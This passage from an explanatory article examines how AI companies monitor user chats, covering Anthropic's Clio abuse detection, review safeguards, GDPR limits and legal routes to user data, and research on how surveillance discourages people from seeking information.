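Clio can also find some abuse that single messages don't reveal. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts whose individual conversations could look harmless but which were producing spam to manipulate search results. To ban those accounts, staff had to be able to trace the group back to its members, so privacy protection was weaker than when Clio is used for research. The minimum group size, which protects people such as a patient with a rare disease, would also hide a single person planning an attack.

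With separate review teams, one employee could judge a chat without seeing the user's name, and another could look up the account only if the first found a serious threat. This would keep strangers from connecting most wrongly flagged users to their secrets. But names often appear in the chats, and the first reviewer couldn't check whether the user had threatened the same person on social media.

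People can defend themselves if they are told about a request for their data. The man in the New York business dispute could ask the judge to block the subpoena because he knew about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about government requests, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. Those promises don't cover cases where a reviewer reads a flagged chat and dismisses the flag, which is probably the more common intrusion.

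Local models offer the strongest protection from company monitoring, but police can still seize the computer.

### Limits in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts this monitoring before any court case begins. A company must have a legal basis for using personal data, collect no more than it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it no longer than necessary. It would have trouble meeting those conditions if it kept everyone's chats for two years in case one proved useful. Keeping only flagged chats is easier to justify, though most flags may be wrong.

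Chats often reveal a person's health, religion or sexuality, and the GDPR has stricter rules for such data. It also limits the use of data about criminal offences, which might include a label such as "planning violence".

People also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a company might break the rule if an employee approves every ban that its software recommends without making a real judgement.

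The legal routes to user data also differ. An Irish company provides OpenAI's services to users in the European Economic Area, and its policy requires a judge's authorisation before it gives Irish police any user data, except in an emergency. Police from other countries generally have to go through Irish legal channels. In the United States, police can get a user's name with a subpoena.

Monitoring can still be lawful. The GDPR recognises preventing fraud as a possible legitimate interest, and companies can make a similar argument for preventing violence. They must then weigh that interest against the rights of users, most of whom are harmless.

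### Does monitoring change what people ask?

The best evidence that surveillance changes what people look up predates chatbots. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the US government's internet surveillance. Views fell by roughly a fifth or more, depending on the measure, and articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same drop. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also found a fall in Google searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

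Neither study could identify the people who had stopped looking. Some may have been would-be terrorists, but would-be terrorists are so rare that nearly all the people who stopped must have been harmless. Interest in terrorism might also have been declining for other reasons, although the comparison articles make this less likely.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this effect for chatbots. There are only accounts like that of the Oklahoma student who stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop. The effect could be larger than for Wikipedia, because people tell chatbots more about themselves, or smaller, because many users don't know that anyone might read their chats.

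An AI company could measure, without identifying anyone, whether monitoring discourages people from asking for help. OpenAI publicised its referrals to the police on 30 October 2026. It could compare the share of chats about domestic violence, suicidal thoughts and drug use in the weeks before and after that date, with questions about cooking as a control. If questions about domestic violence fell by 10% while cooking questions stayed level, some victims had probably stopped asking for help. The company would still need a survey to find out how many, because some of the missing users might be abusers and others might have moved to a chatbot they trusted more.
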